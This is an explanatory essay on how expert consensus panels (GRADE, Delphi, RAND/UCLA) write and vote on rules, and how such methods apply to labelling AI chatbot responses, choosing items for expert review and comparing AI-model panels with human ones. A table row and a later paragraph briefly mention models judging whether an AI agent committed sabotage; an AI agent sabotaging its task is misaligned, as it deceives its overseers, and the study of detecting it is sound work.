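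## Guideline panels as a way to write labelling rules

A panel can also write a rule for others to apply. For the distressed man's message, the panellists would decide what any reply to such a message must contain, and ordinary raters would then apply the rule to thousands of replies. If 20 panellists spend an hour on a rule that covers 2,000 items, they use 36 seconds of expert time per item, compared with more than two hours for a single reply in the nominal group. But a mistake in the rule affects every item it covers, and raters who follow the rule carefully will all agree with one another even though it is wrong.

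### From a question to a recommendation

Guideline panels write this kind of rule for doctors. Many of them use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for grading the evidence and then the advice. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008), in *GRADE*, warn that panels can give misguided advice if they ignore the quality of the evidence, and cite hormone replacement therapy after the menopause as an example. A panel works in four steps.

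1. The panellists frame a question in neutral words. They name the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter.
2. Researchers summarise the evidence and grade its quality as high, moderate, low or very low. They can mark randomised trials down for poor design and mark observational studies up from "low".
3. The panellists weigh benefits against harms, burdens and costs, and consider how much patients differ in what they value.
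4. They make a strong recommendation, a weak one (many guidelines say "conditional") or none.

Jaeschke, Guyatt and colleagues (2008), in *Use of GRADE grid to reach decisions on clinical practice guidelines*, found that framing the question was the hardest part. They also explain how strong and weak recommendations differ in practice. Most patients should get a strongly recommended treatment, so an inspector can check how often doctors give it. Many patients would reasonably refuse a weakly recommended one, so the inspector can only check whether the doctor discussed the choice. Similarly, a strong labelling rule can be a pass-or-fail item in a rubric, but a weak rule requires the rater to judge whether the response suited the user.

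The word "conditional" can be ambiguous in labelling rules. For Jaeschke and colleagues, a weak recommendation means that the panel is not confident about the balance of benefits and harms. *ERNICA guidelines for the management of rectosigmoid Hirschsprung's disease*, on a bowel disorder present from birth, instead uses "conditional" when the right course depends on the patient's values, the available resources or the setting. Raters can do little with a rule that only records the panel's uncertainty, but they can apply one that depends on circumstances if the panel writes down which ones.

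### Voting on direction and strength

Jaeschke and colleagues worked on guidelines for the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, a group of more than 50 experts on severe infection. The experts disagreed mainly about how strong their recommendations should be. Email discussion did not settle this, so the campaign held anonymous votes using a form called the GRADE grid, which offers five options from "definitely do it" to "definitely don't do it". A recommendation needed at least 50 percent of the votes in its favour and less than 20 percent for the alternative. A strong recommendation needed at least 70 percent of the panel to vote for "strong".

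Jaeschke and colleagues published the votes on four treatments. The last column applies the campaign's thresholds to them.

| Treatment | Strong for | Weak for | Neutral | Weak against | Strong against | Result by the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids, when blood pressure responds to initial treatment | 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | None |
| Steroids, when it responds poorly | 5 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Weak for |
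| Preventive antibiotics for patients on ventilators | 0 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 | None |
| Activated protein C, when the risk of death is high | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Weak for |

In the first row, 12 of 21 panellists (57 percent) opposed steroids, but five (24 percent) favoured them, above the 20 percent limit. Jaeschke and colleagues still describe a clear preference for weak recommendations on both steroid questions, without explaining why the limit didn't apply.

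The vote on activated protein C shows that agreement among panellists does not guarantee a sound recommendation. Of 22 panellists, 21 favoured the drug, but its manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 after a new trial found that it did not reduce deaths. The panel had doubts about how strongly to recommend the drug, and those doubts turned out to be more useful than the near-unanimous vote in its favour.

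Some later panels use the campaign's thresholds, including the one planned in *A protocol of Chinese expert consensuses for the management of health risk*. Others have changed them. Under *Protocol for a clinical practice guideline on acupuncture*, a box of the grid that receives more than half of the votes decides both the direction and the strength of the recommendation. If 11 of 20 panellists voted strongly for a treatment and nine voted strongly against it, the acupuncture panel would issue a strong recommendation, while the sepsis panel would issue none because it limits opposing votes. A developer writing safety rules should keep that limit, because a rule that nearly half of the experts consider harmful is a poor basis for thousands of labels.

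### Conflicts of interest

Critics of the sepsis campaign's earlier guidelines had alleged that the drug industry manipulated their academic authors, which was one reason for adopting a formal vote. Jaeschke and colleagues kept the ballot private so that panellists could speak freely. They acknowledge that open voting might restrain people from voting in their own interest, but they relied on a balanced membership to limit the effect of conflicts of interest.

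The panel behind *Canadian Association of Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guideline for Immunizations* let people with direct conflicts involving vaccine manufacturers join the discussion but not the vote. This keeps their knowledge available but also lets them persuade the voters, so a stricter panel might hear their evidence and then exclude them from the discussion.

Panelists' professions, as well as money, can bias their judgments. Coulter and colleagues describe a comparison of two panels on spinal manipulation for back pain, one with members from several professions and one with only specialists in the treatment. Panelists who used spinal manipulation judged it appropriate for more conditions than those who did not. They may have known more about it or been defending their work.

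Similar conflicts of interest would arise on a panel that writes rules for a chatbot. A reminder that the chatbot is not a professional may protect the developer from lawsuits as well as protect users, so the developer's employees have a stake in whether the panel requires it. They could explain what the system can do, but neither they nor whoever drafted the proposed rule should vote on what clinicians consider safe.

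### Whether another panel would write the same rule

An ideal test would give several guideline panels the same evidence and compare their recommendations. The parallel RAND/UCLA panels come closest to this, and they disagreed often enough to double the apparent rate of overuse.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the British health service, used a committee to develop advice on feeding newborn babies through a vein. Trials that withheld nutrients would have been unethical. *A demonstration of using formal consensus methods within guideline development* (Carter, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers took 28 statements from ten guidelines they had rated as high quality. Committee members, including two mothers of babies who had needed this feeding, scored each statement anonymously from 1 to 9. The chair did not vote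 because he had helped to prepare the statements.

A statement passed if at least 80 percent of members scored it 7 or higher. Ten passed the first vote. The researchers reworded nine others in response to written comments, and seven of those passed a second vote. The committee rejected the remaining 11 of 28 statements, all taken from respected guidelines. This count overstates the conflict between the panels, since members found some statements merely ambiguous, but it shows that a rule that satisfied one group of experts may be unusable for another.

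Some differences between labelling rules are also reasonable. *Recommendations for Stress Ulcer Prophylaxis in Critically Ill Adults*, a joint Saudi and Scandinavian guideline, marks each recommendation as adopted, adapted or new according to how far local circumstances differ. A developer could adopt the same rule in every country for asking about suicidal thoughts, but adapt the rule on crisis phone numbers to each one.

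It is harder to say whether a formal procedure changes the result. The sepsis campaign's steroid subcommittee had wanted two strong recommendations, one for and one against, and the full panel's votes supported neither. But members had objected by email before anyone used the grid, so ordinary discussion might have had the same effect. At NICE, the committee openly discussed the 17 accepted statements and rewrote them to add detail, so the final recommendations came partly from the informal process the vote was supposed to improve on. Nobody ran a second committee without the vote, so Carter and colleagues can show that the procedure was more transparent, but not that it led to different advice.

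### A rule about reminders

The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed about whether a chatbot must say it is not a professional. Suppose a developer gives this question to a panel of 20 clinicians and former patients. The proposition is "Stating that the chatbot is an AI and not a mental health professional, compared with not stating it". The outcomes are whether users mistake the chatbot for a clinician, whether they put off care and whether they stop talking.

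Suppose also that the researchers find only surveys and case reports, and grade the evidence as very low quality. The panellists notice that they are picturing different users, so they vote on three situations separately, using the sepsis campaign's thresholds.

| User's situation | Strong for | Weak for | Neutral | Weak against | Strong against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if they are talking to a real therapist | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Strong rule |
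| Asks for a diagnosis or treatment | 6 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Conditional rule |
| Is distressed and has just begun to talk | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 | No rule |

The panel could turn the votes into these rubric lines:

- **Strong rule:** "If the user asks whether they are talking to a therapist, the response must say that it comes from an AI and not a professional. Fail the response if it doesn't."
- **Conditional rule:** "If the user asks for a diagnosis or treatment and seems to be relying on the chatbot instead of a clinician, the response should say that it is not a professional. If the user already has a clinician, do not deduct points for leaving this out."
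- **No rule:** "The panel did not agree about users who are distressed and have just begun to talk (nine for, nine against, two neutral). Note whether the reminder appears, but do not score it."

The first situation can justify a strong rule despite the poor evidence, because an honest answer has very little downside and a false one would deceive the user. The second rule needs its condition because raters would otherwise see a weak recommendation and have to guess when to enforce it.

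The distressed man falls into the third group. The panellists who want a reminder fear that he will treat the chatbot as a substitute for help, while the others fear that he will take the reminder as a brush-off. The developer should record both reasons with the vote. *German guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of squamous-cell carcinoma and adenocarcinoma*, which covers cancer of the oesophagus, classifies support below 50 percent as "dissent". The developer may still have to choose how its chatbot will behave, but it can present that choice as company policy rather than clinical consensus.

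### How clinicians wrote rubrics for AI tests

OpenAI had physicians write the rules for HealthBench, its 2025 test of how AI models respond to questions about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth −10 to 10 points. Most apply to a single conversation, so they work more like an answer key than a guideline.

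A smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, is closer to a set of general rules. It uses 34 criteria across many conversations, and the newsletter AINews reports that a criterion counts for a conversation only if most of the physicians who reviewed it found it appropriate there. That vote has no equivalent of GRADE's evidence summary. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria "without a transparent rationale", and proposes software that derives criteria from published guidelines instead. This should work well for drug doses, but it would help less in judging whether a reminder sounds cold, unless a guideline already covers that.

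*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether a response met one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases. Nearly all cases had only two raters, so pairs agreed about 78 percent of the time. But physicians marked criteria as met in 77 percent of judgments, so they would agree about 65 percent of the time by chance. By a rough calculation, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a little under 0.4.

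Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing, but not when only the medicine was uncertain. Physicians had separately tagged the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The raters disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4 percent of those with only medical uncertainty, and 13.2 percent of those with neither. Adding missing facts to test conversations therefore looks worthwhile, although these tags explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

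In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests how well AI models help clinicians with their work. The Becker's Physician Leadership article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* describes conversations written by physicians and several levels of physician scoring. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics, but it does not explain how the company settles disagreements among the physicians.

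That omission makes scores harder to interpret. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports HealthBench Professional scores for ten leading models. Of six medical specialties, psychiatry had the lowest median score, at 49.4 out of 100, and individual models scored from 23.0 to 70.2. A low score could mean a model gave poor advice, or that it broke rules other psychiatrists would reject.

Other teams have used simpler checks. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts independently voted to keep or delete each proposed criterion and suggested changes. Two votes were enough to keep it. A two-to-one vote is 67 percent in favour, below the Canadian immunisation panel's 75 percent threshold, and 33 percent against, above the sepsis campaign's 20 percent limit. With three experts, only a unanimous vote would meet either standard.

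Some researchers have used formal consensus methods to write answer keys. *The Integration of AI into the Nursing Process* used a two-round Delphi with a 60 percent threshold to choose the care plans it compared with ChatGPT's. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* compares AI answers with statements from a three-round Delphi that 58 of 77 surgeons completed, and stresses that the statements are expert opinion, not clinical truth. For *DeepCRCEval* (2024), a study of AI comments on computer code, three of the study's own authors judged tone and context in nominal group sessions, which is the sort of conflict that guideline panels try to avoid. The panellists in *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* ranked options to settle criteria rather than answers.

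### Whether clear rules remove disagreement

Clear rules help raters agree. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria for replies to users with psychosis. They tried the criteria on three practice cases and rewrote the definitions that produced poor agreement. Two raters then independently made 448 judgments each, with a kappa of 0.80.

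Raters can apply a criterion they disagree with. One criterion counts any challenge to a user's delusion as unsafe, because it may lead the user to look for more reasons to believe the delusion. A clinician who thinks gentle questioning can help would still have to answer "yes" when a reply questions the delusion.

*PanCanBench* (2026), a test of advice on pancreatic cancer, is an extreme case of this approach. It words every criterion so that a pre-medical student can apply it without expert judgment. The experts therefore exercise all their judgment, and have any disagreements, while wording the criteria. This is a reasonable trade-off if the developer also publishes the vote on each criterion.

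Disagreement can also return when raters apply a rule. The conditional rule on reminders depends on whether a user "seems to be relying on the chatbot", and two raters may read the same message differently. Examples of borderline cases would help. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two experts had revised a set of rules for labelling tutoring sessions in weekly meetings over six months. AI models following those rules matched the experts' agreed labels 57.8 percent of the time. The researchers also had experts label difficult cases and explain their reasons, and an AI model used their answers to revise an early draft of the rules. Accuracy with the new rules was 64.9 percent. When experts instead answered general questions without seeing the cases, accuracy reached 60.5 percent at best.

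A panel should therefore draft its rules from real disputed responses and not just from principles. Even with the best set of rules, the AI models mislabelled about a third of the items. Some of those errors may come from the models themselves, but experts also seem to use distinctions that they don't manage to write down.

Borgohain and Mariathas are more pessimistic about rules in general and conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much. They found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Their data can't fully support the conclusion, because physicians had already vetted all 34 criteria, so the comparison leaves out the vague ones that a rewrite would improve most. No physician judged the same case twice, so careless errors may also account for some of the remaining disagreement.

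A developer could measure how much disagreement comes from the rubric itself by asking two panels to write rubrics separately from the same evidence. New raters would then all label the same responses, with half the raters using each rubric. Suppose raters who share a rubric agree on 95 percent of responses, but raters with different rubrics agree on only 70 percent. Most of the disagreement between raters with different rubrics would then come from differences between the panels, which better rater training could not reduce.

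## Choosing which items a panel should see, and whether AI can replace it

Even with good rules, raters will disagree about some responses, and a developer with a large dataset can send only a small part of it to a panel.

### What a panel costs

Suppose three raters each spend three minutes on an item, for a total of nine person-minutes. If nine panellists each rate the item twice, at three minutes per rating, and discuss it together for six minutes, they spend 108 person-minutes. For 100,000 items, the raters need 15,000 hours and the panel needs 180,000, which is about 100 people working full time for a year. The difference in cost would be even larger, since a psychiatrist's hour costs more than a crowd worker's.

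If the raters judge every item and the panel sees only 4.2 percent of them, the panel adds 7,560 hours, for a total of 22,560. The 4.2 percent comes from one stage of a test of AI tutors in *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026). Three crowd workers judged whether each student question posed the risk the researchers had assigned to it, answering "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure". All three gave different answers on 152 of 3,600 items, and a senior researcher decided those.

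Most developers should expect to send a higher share of items to a panel. Hazra and colleagues did not send two-to-one splits to a panel, so their rule would select nothing if raters had only two labels to choose from. In the two preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, raters favoured different responses in 24 percent of comparisons in one and 39 percent in the other. Sending all of those to a panel would take 43,200 or 70,200 hours per 100,000 items.

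Even the 4.2 percent is uncertain. Hazra and colleagues also write that each of the 24 workers labelled 150 items. That makes 3,600 labels, enough for only 1,200 items with three labels each. If the 152 disputes came from 1,200 items, the share would be 12.7 percent and the panel would need 22,800 hours. Three minutes per item is also realistic only for short texts, since undergraduates in an earlier stage took about 2.5 minutes for a single question and 6 for a whole conversation.

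### Four ways to select items

| Send an item when | What this finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree | Unclear items and conflicting standards | Errors that all the raters share |
| A wrong label could do serious harm | Dangerous responses, even if raters agree | Harms that nobody thought to look for |
| AI models disagree | Hard items, before anyone has rated them | Errors that the models share |
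| A random draw picks it | Every kind of error, in proportion | Most individual errors |

Disagreement between raters is the easiest signal to get because the ratings already exist, but it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a panel would have a 40 percent chance of changing the label on a disputed reply about a cover letter, and a 2 percent chance of changing the label on an undisputed reply about a drug dose. If a wrong label on the drug-dose reply does 100 times as much damage, sending that reply to the panel is worth five times as much (0.02 × 100 against 0.4 × 1).

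The developer has to guess both numbers. Selecting items by subject, such as medicines, self-harm or children, is probably safer than selecting them by the raters' own harm scores, because a rater who overlooks a danger will also give the response a low harm score.

Unanimous items need checking too, because raters who share a gap in knowledge can all be wrong together, though independent slips seldom have this effect. Three raters who don't know that ibuprofen interacts with lithium would all accept the reply that recommended ibuprofen to someone taking lithium, and a rule that selects items by disagreement would not send that reply to the panel.

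A random sample of unanimous items can be used to estimate how often this happens. A sample of 500 would take the panel 900 hours. If the panel changed ten of the labels, the estimated rate would be 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.6 percent. In a dataset with 90,000 unanimous items, that is between about 1,000 and 3,300 labels that a panel would change. The other three rules cannot be used for this estimate because they deliberately select unusual items. Because the panel can also be wrong, the rate at which it would overrule the raters is not quite the same as their error rate.

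### Using disagreement between AI models

In the tutoring study by He and colleagues, disagreement between AI models determined which cases the experts saw. Six models from different companies applied an early set of rules, with 30 possible labels, to 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers measured the models' disagreement on each remark by its normalised entropy:

D = −Σ p_c log₂(p_c) / log₂(n)

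Here p_c is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. With six models, D is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. A five-to-one split gives 0.25, a three-to-three split 0.39, and a split into three pairs 0.61. On a task with only two labels, D cannot exceed 0.39 for six models, so a developer should not copy a cut-off from a task with more labels.

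He and his colleagues then chose 12 labels and picked ten remarks for each. They favoured remarks that brought in a new competing label and used entropy to break ties. The two experts each labelled 60 of these remarks and explained their choices without seeing the models' output, which took them an average of 2.8 hours.

The rules that an AI model rewrote using these answers helped most with the labels the models had disagreed on. The weighted F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.57 on those labels and from 0.66 to 0.73 on the labels the models had disagreed on least. The starting score of 0.66 suggests that the models often agreed on a wrong label, so their agreement isn't enough reason to skip an item.

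The researchers go too far in presenting this as a way to shorten months of expert work to days. The two experts had already spent six months on the project, about 300 hours each by their own estimate, before they labelled these cases, and their three hours of explanations drew on that work. The study also had no comparison group of randomly chosen remarks, so it cannot show how much the selection rule contributed.

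The study suggests that having experts edit AI-drafted rules may not be a good use of their time. The original rules scored 53.4 percent accuracy. After experts reviewed and edited them, accuracy was 52.0 or 53.7 percent, depending on what the researchers did with the rules the experts hadn't reviewed.

He and colleagues had first tried to simulate the experts' discussions. They took 336 remarks on which the two experts had initially disagreed and gave each expert's label to a separate copy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The copies debated for up to ten rounds. Their decision matched the experts' eventual consensus on 52.1 percent of the remarks, and on 47.6 percent when each copy also had a persona based on the expert's doctoral thesis.

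If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, a coin toss would do about as well. The scoring was slightly harsh because it counted the 36 to 38 unfinished debates as wrong. Among debates that reached a decision, the match rates were about 59 and 53 percent. A newer model might do better, but the experts may also have relied on reasons missing from their labels and theses.

### AI panels compared

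Several 2026 studies tested groups of AI models more thoroughly. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas had small models discuss questions in a chat room (*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*). Wang, Singh and colleagues had a moderated panel look for mistakes in long chains of reasoning (*Reasoning Jury*). Reese and colleagues took a majority vote of three AI judges on their criteria for replies to users with psychosis. Shao tested whether AI groups agree as often as the people they stand in for (*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*).

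| Study | Task | Panel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues | Estimate the number of disks in a jar (14 photographs) | Three small models from different companies | Error of 0.164 after discussion, 0.195 for the average of their first answers |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues | Spot sabotage by an AI agent (25 cases) | The same three models | Discussion beat averaging in 19 cases |
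| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues | Forecast the 2026 football World Cup (44 events) | The same three models | Discussion beat averaging on 31 events |
| Wang and colleagues | Find wrong steps in 200 solutions to maths problems | Three copies of one model | Score of 82.3, against 69.3 for the best copy alone |
| Reese and colleagues | Apply seven safety criteria to 64 replies | Majority vote of three models | Kappa with human consensus of 0.74, against 0.75 for the best model alone |
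| Shao | Replay 45 human discussions of a logic puzzle | One AI agent per participant | Unanimous in 85.2 or 95.6 percent of groups, against 51.1 percent for people |

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' models answered privately, then discussed the question for up to ten rounds with instructions to seek consensus. On every task except the football, they then answered privately again. Discussion also beat averaging on a fourth task, predicting which of 100 research papers a conference had accepted. The gains were modest. On the jar task, a typical estimate went from being wrong by a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5, converted from the logarithmic scale the researchers used. Models that were shown each other's estimates without discussing them also improved, but by less.

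On three of the four tasks, one model alone beat the whole group. Google's model did best on the jar and football tasks, and Anthropic's did best on the papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues reply that nobody could have known in advance which model to choose. That is a good argument when the task is forecasting, but a developer with a few hundred expert labels could test each model on them first.

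### When copies of one model help

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion, but Wang and colleagues got one of their best results from three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The tasks probably explain the difference. If a model misjudges the size of a jar, its copies will tend to err in the same direction, but when the task is to list mistakes, one copy may find a wrong step that the others missed.

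Wang and colleagues' procedure takes advantage of this. Each juror first lists the defects it finds, giving the step, severity and evidence for each. A moderator then decides which juror speaks next and what that juror should address. The moderator never sees the problem or the solution, so that it has less opportunity to steer the verdict. A defect enters the final list if most jurors endorse it or nobody contests it. The score in the table combines the share of wrong steps the jury caught with the share of sound steps it did not flag.

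Most of the benefit came from the jurors' separate lists. Merging them did nearly as well as discussion overall, and better in two of the six panels tested. A majority vote scored roughly 9 to 26 points lower than discussion, because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same step. The choice of moderator changed the score by about three points in the panels where the researchers varied it.

For AI feedback, this suggests pooling the judges' findings when they are asked "What is wrong with this reply?", because a majority vote could discard the one warning about lithium. Checking all 200 solutions cost $12.35 with the panel, compared with $79.13 for a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 73.7. However, a single GPT-5.4 judge scored 83.9, so a panel is not always the most accurate choice.

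In Reese and colleagues' study, the judges' combined vote did no better than the best single judge, probably because the judges differed in quality. The judges' individual kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56.

### Accuracy and fidelity are different tests

An AI panel can match the majority label and still misrepresent how much people disagreed. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of 100 comparisons. One AI panel votes unanimously for the more popular response on every comparison. It matches all 100 majority labels, but a developer who read its votes would conclude that nobody disagreed. A second AI panel splits 60 to 40 in the same direction as the people. It reproduces their disagreement, but a randomly chosen vote from this panel would match the majority label only 60 percent of the time.

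Shao's study is the most direct test of fidelity. The human groups had discussed which of four cards to turn over to check a rule, such as that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Shao gave each AI agent one participant's answer from before the discussion. The agents then discussed the puzzle, using one DeepSeek model in either its chat mode or its slower reasoning mode.

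A fifth of participants never posted a message, and the share of human groups counted as unanimous ranged from 24 to 57 percent across all 100 groups, depending on how those participants were treated. The table therefore uses only the 45 groups in which everyone posted. Shao chose this restriction after seeing the results, but a separate comparison based on the answers people submitted, covering 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points.

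Agreement among the agents was weak evidence that their answer was correct. Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that a model could not recall the famous solution. The reasoning agents still agreed in 98.7 percent of groups, and in 74.0 percent of groups they agreed on a wrong answer. Among people working on the original puzzle, 13 percent of groups agreed on a wrong answer.

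A further check separated the effect of discussion from that of similarity between the agents. When the chat agents could not read each other's messages, 26.3 percent of groups were unanimous and right, and 4.7 percent were unanimous and wrong. When they could, the share that was unanimous and right roughly doubled to 55.0 percent, and the share that was unanimous and wrong rose almost sevenfold to 32.0 percent.

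The bias may not always run in that direction. In a classroom discussion with 20 participants about the ethics of using AI in hiring, Shao's agents changed their opinions less than the students did. A developer therefore cannot correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement, especially on questions about standards.

The panels that became more accurate also lost most of their dissent. After the models in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' study discussed the sabotage cases, each could privately give any score, but 417 of 447 scores exactly matched the group's consensus. Such agreement may be harmless when the agent either did or did not commit sabotage, but a panel considering the distressed man's message should be able to stay divided.

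Some measures don't test fidelity, although they appear to. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected five human labels for each of 10,500 items. They counted an AI answer as correct if at least two people had given it, which sensibly allows for two defensible answers. To test whether AI matched the spread of human labels, they added the AI system as a sixth rater and recalculated kappa.

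A system can raise its score on that second measure by siding with the majority. On an item where people split three to two, 40 percent of rater pairs agree. A sixth vote for the majority raises this to 47 percent, while a vote for the minority leaves it at 40. On one dataset about the privacy of medical information, adding Ke and colleagues' best system to the human raters raised kappa from 0.39 to 0.41. A system that agrees with people more than they agree with each other has not reproduced their disagreement. A better test is to compare the full spread of answers, as *AcuityBench* did with emergency physicians.

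### Judging safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests AI on judgments that have no answer key. Models see two AI safety research proposals and try to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval around 60 percent runs from about 50 to 70 percent, so the best model may have done little better than chance. The sample is also too small to distinguish between models with similar scores.

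The test may also have limited both the human experts and the AI model too much. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post estimated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the model did little reasoning and could not search the web.

Anthropic explains that people often disagree about research proposals, which leaves the right answer unclear, so the researchers looked for pairs on which people agreed. That is a reasonable way to build a test, but it removes the disputed pairs, which are the ones a developer would want a panel to judge. The models struggled even on the pairs that remained.

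A developer who hopes to replace a human panel should test the AI on disputed items from its own data. Two human panels and the AI panel could judge the same few hundred items separately. The target would be for the AI panel to agree with the human panels as closely as they agree with each other, both on the labels and on how the votes divide.

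## What a consensus label hides and how to keep it on record

A developer can compare how two panels' votes split only if someone kept the votes. Suppose nine clinicians compare the two replies to the distressed man, and the dataset records only "A is better". The panel might have reached that label as follows.

| Detail | What happened | What the label "A" hides |
|---|---|---|
| Final vote | Five for A, four for B | One changed vote would have reversed the label |
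| First round | Three for A, six for B | The discussion reversed the result |
| Reasons | The two who switched learned that B's crisis number doesn't work in the man's country | With a working number, B might have won |
| Invitations | Only clinicians | Nobody voted as a former user of a crisis line |
| Moderator's question | "Which reply would you rather defend to a colleague?" | "Which reply would help him more?" might have split the panel differently |
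| Threshold | Simple majority | Under a 70 percent rule, the panel had no result |

Expert panels label few items, but those items can have a large effect on a model. Jafari and colleagues cite research in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task, so a disagreement among a handful of experts could shape the finished system. They call aggregated labels "arithmetic compromises" that erase the experts' different philosophies. With a majority label, the four clinicians who preferred B have no influence on the result, so it isn't a compromise.

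### A narrow win looks like a unanimous one

Let d be A's reward minus B's. If the developer trains a reward model on all nine votes, the average loss for this pair is

loss = −(5/9) log σ(d) − (4/9) log σ(−d)

As in the five-rater example, the loss is lowest where σ(d) equals the share of votes for A. Here that share is 5/9, which gives d = ln(5/4), or about 0.22. If only the winning label is kept, the loss is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d increases and never reaches a minimum.

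| A's lead (d) | Predicted chance that a rater prefers A | Average loss, all nine votes | Loss, winning label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.22 | 56% | 0.687 | 0.588 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.758 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.016 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.796 | 0.018 |

The last column would be the same if all nine clinicians had chosen A. A lead of 4 is the best option in the table when only the label is used, but it is much worse than no lead at all when all the votes are used.

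### The threshold

Researchers define consensus in very different ways. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* summarises earlier reviews of Delphi studies, one of which found 11 statistical definitions of consensus and another of which found cut-offs from 20 to 100 percent agreement. In one review, 89 percent of studies defined consensus in advance, compared with between 43 and 47 percent in three others.

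Suppose 80 percent of a panel accepts a statement. The panel has reached consensus under the 70 percent rule in *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* used an 85 percent threshold, so the same statement would go to another round. If it still fell short, the researchers would report it as an area of divergence instead of dropping it.

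A percentage also does not show how many people voted. The Guatemalan panel had 16 members in the first round, 11 in the second and 12 in the third, so the 70 percent rule required 12, 8 and 9 votes. In the second round, eight people, half of the original panel, could settle a statement. The researchers published the counts as well as the percentages, so readers can see this.

A developer should record both the consensus threshold and the date the organiser fixed it. This is to rule out the selective reporting that Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018) warn about in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*.

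### Who sits on the panel

Panels recruited in the same way still disagree with one another, as the parallel RAND/UCLA panels did. Deliberately choosing different kinds of members can also push the result in a predictable direction.

In *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, Hutchings and Raine (2006) examined 22 studies that compared participants within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Clinicians who perform a procedure tended to find it more appropriate than clinicians who don't. People whose work would be judged by a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than other people were. An AI company's engineers might react similarly to a rubric that will be used to grade their model. Hutchings and Raine found no clear pattern by country, and little general evidence about any characteristic except specialty. Developers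 can't conclude from this gap in the research that age, seniority or nationality makes no difference. Hutchings and Raine recommend panels with several specialties.

A mixed panel can still hide a split between professions. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, reanalysed the scores of a nine-member RAND panel on surgery for a swollen abdominal aorta, the body's main artery. Across 782 scenarios, the three vascular surgeons rated the appropriateness of surgery at 5.1 on average, and the other six physicians rated it at 4.5. The panel rated whether surgery was necessary for 221 scenarios, with averages of 6.8 and 5.8. The researchers conclude that this split explains why the panel's ratings differed so much from the recommendations of vascular surgeons' societies.

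In an invented example, three surgeons score an operation 7 and six other physicians score it 4. The median is 4, so the rating is "uncertain". If the panel had six surgeons and three other physicians, and each group scored the same way, the median would be 7 and the rating "appropriate". Neither panel would meet the RAND/UCLA counting test for disagreement, because nobody gave a score of 3 or below.

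Specialists don't always favor their own treatment. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) first reported the comparison of two panels on spinal manipulation. Even the specialists' panel was more likely to rate a scenario inappropriate than appropriate.

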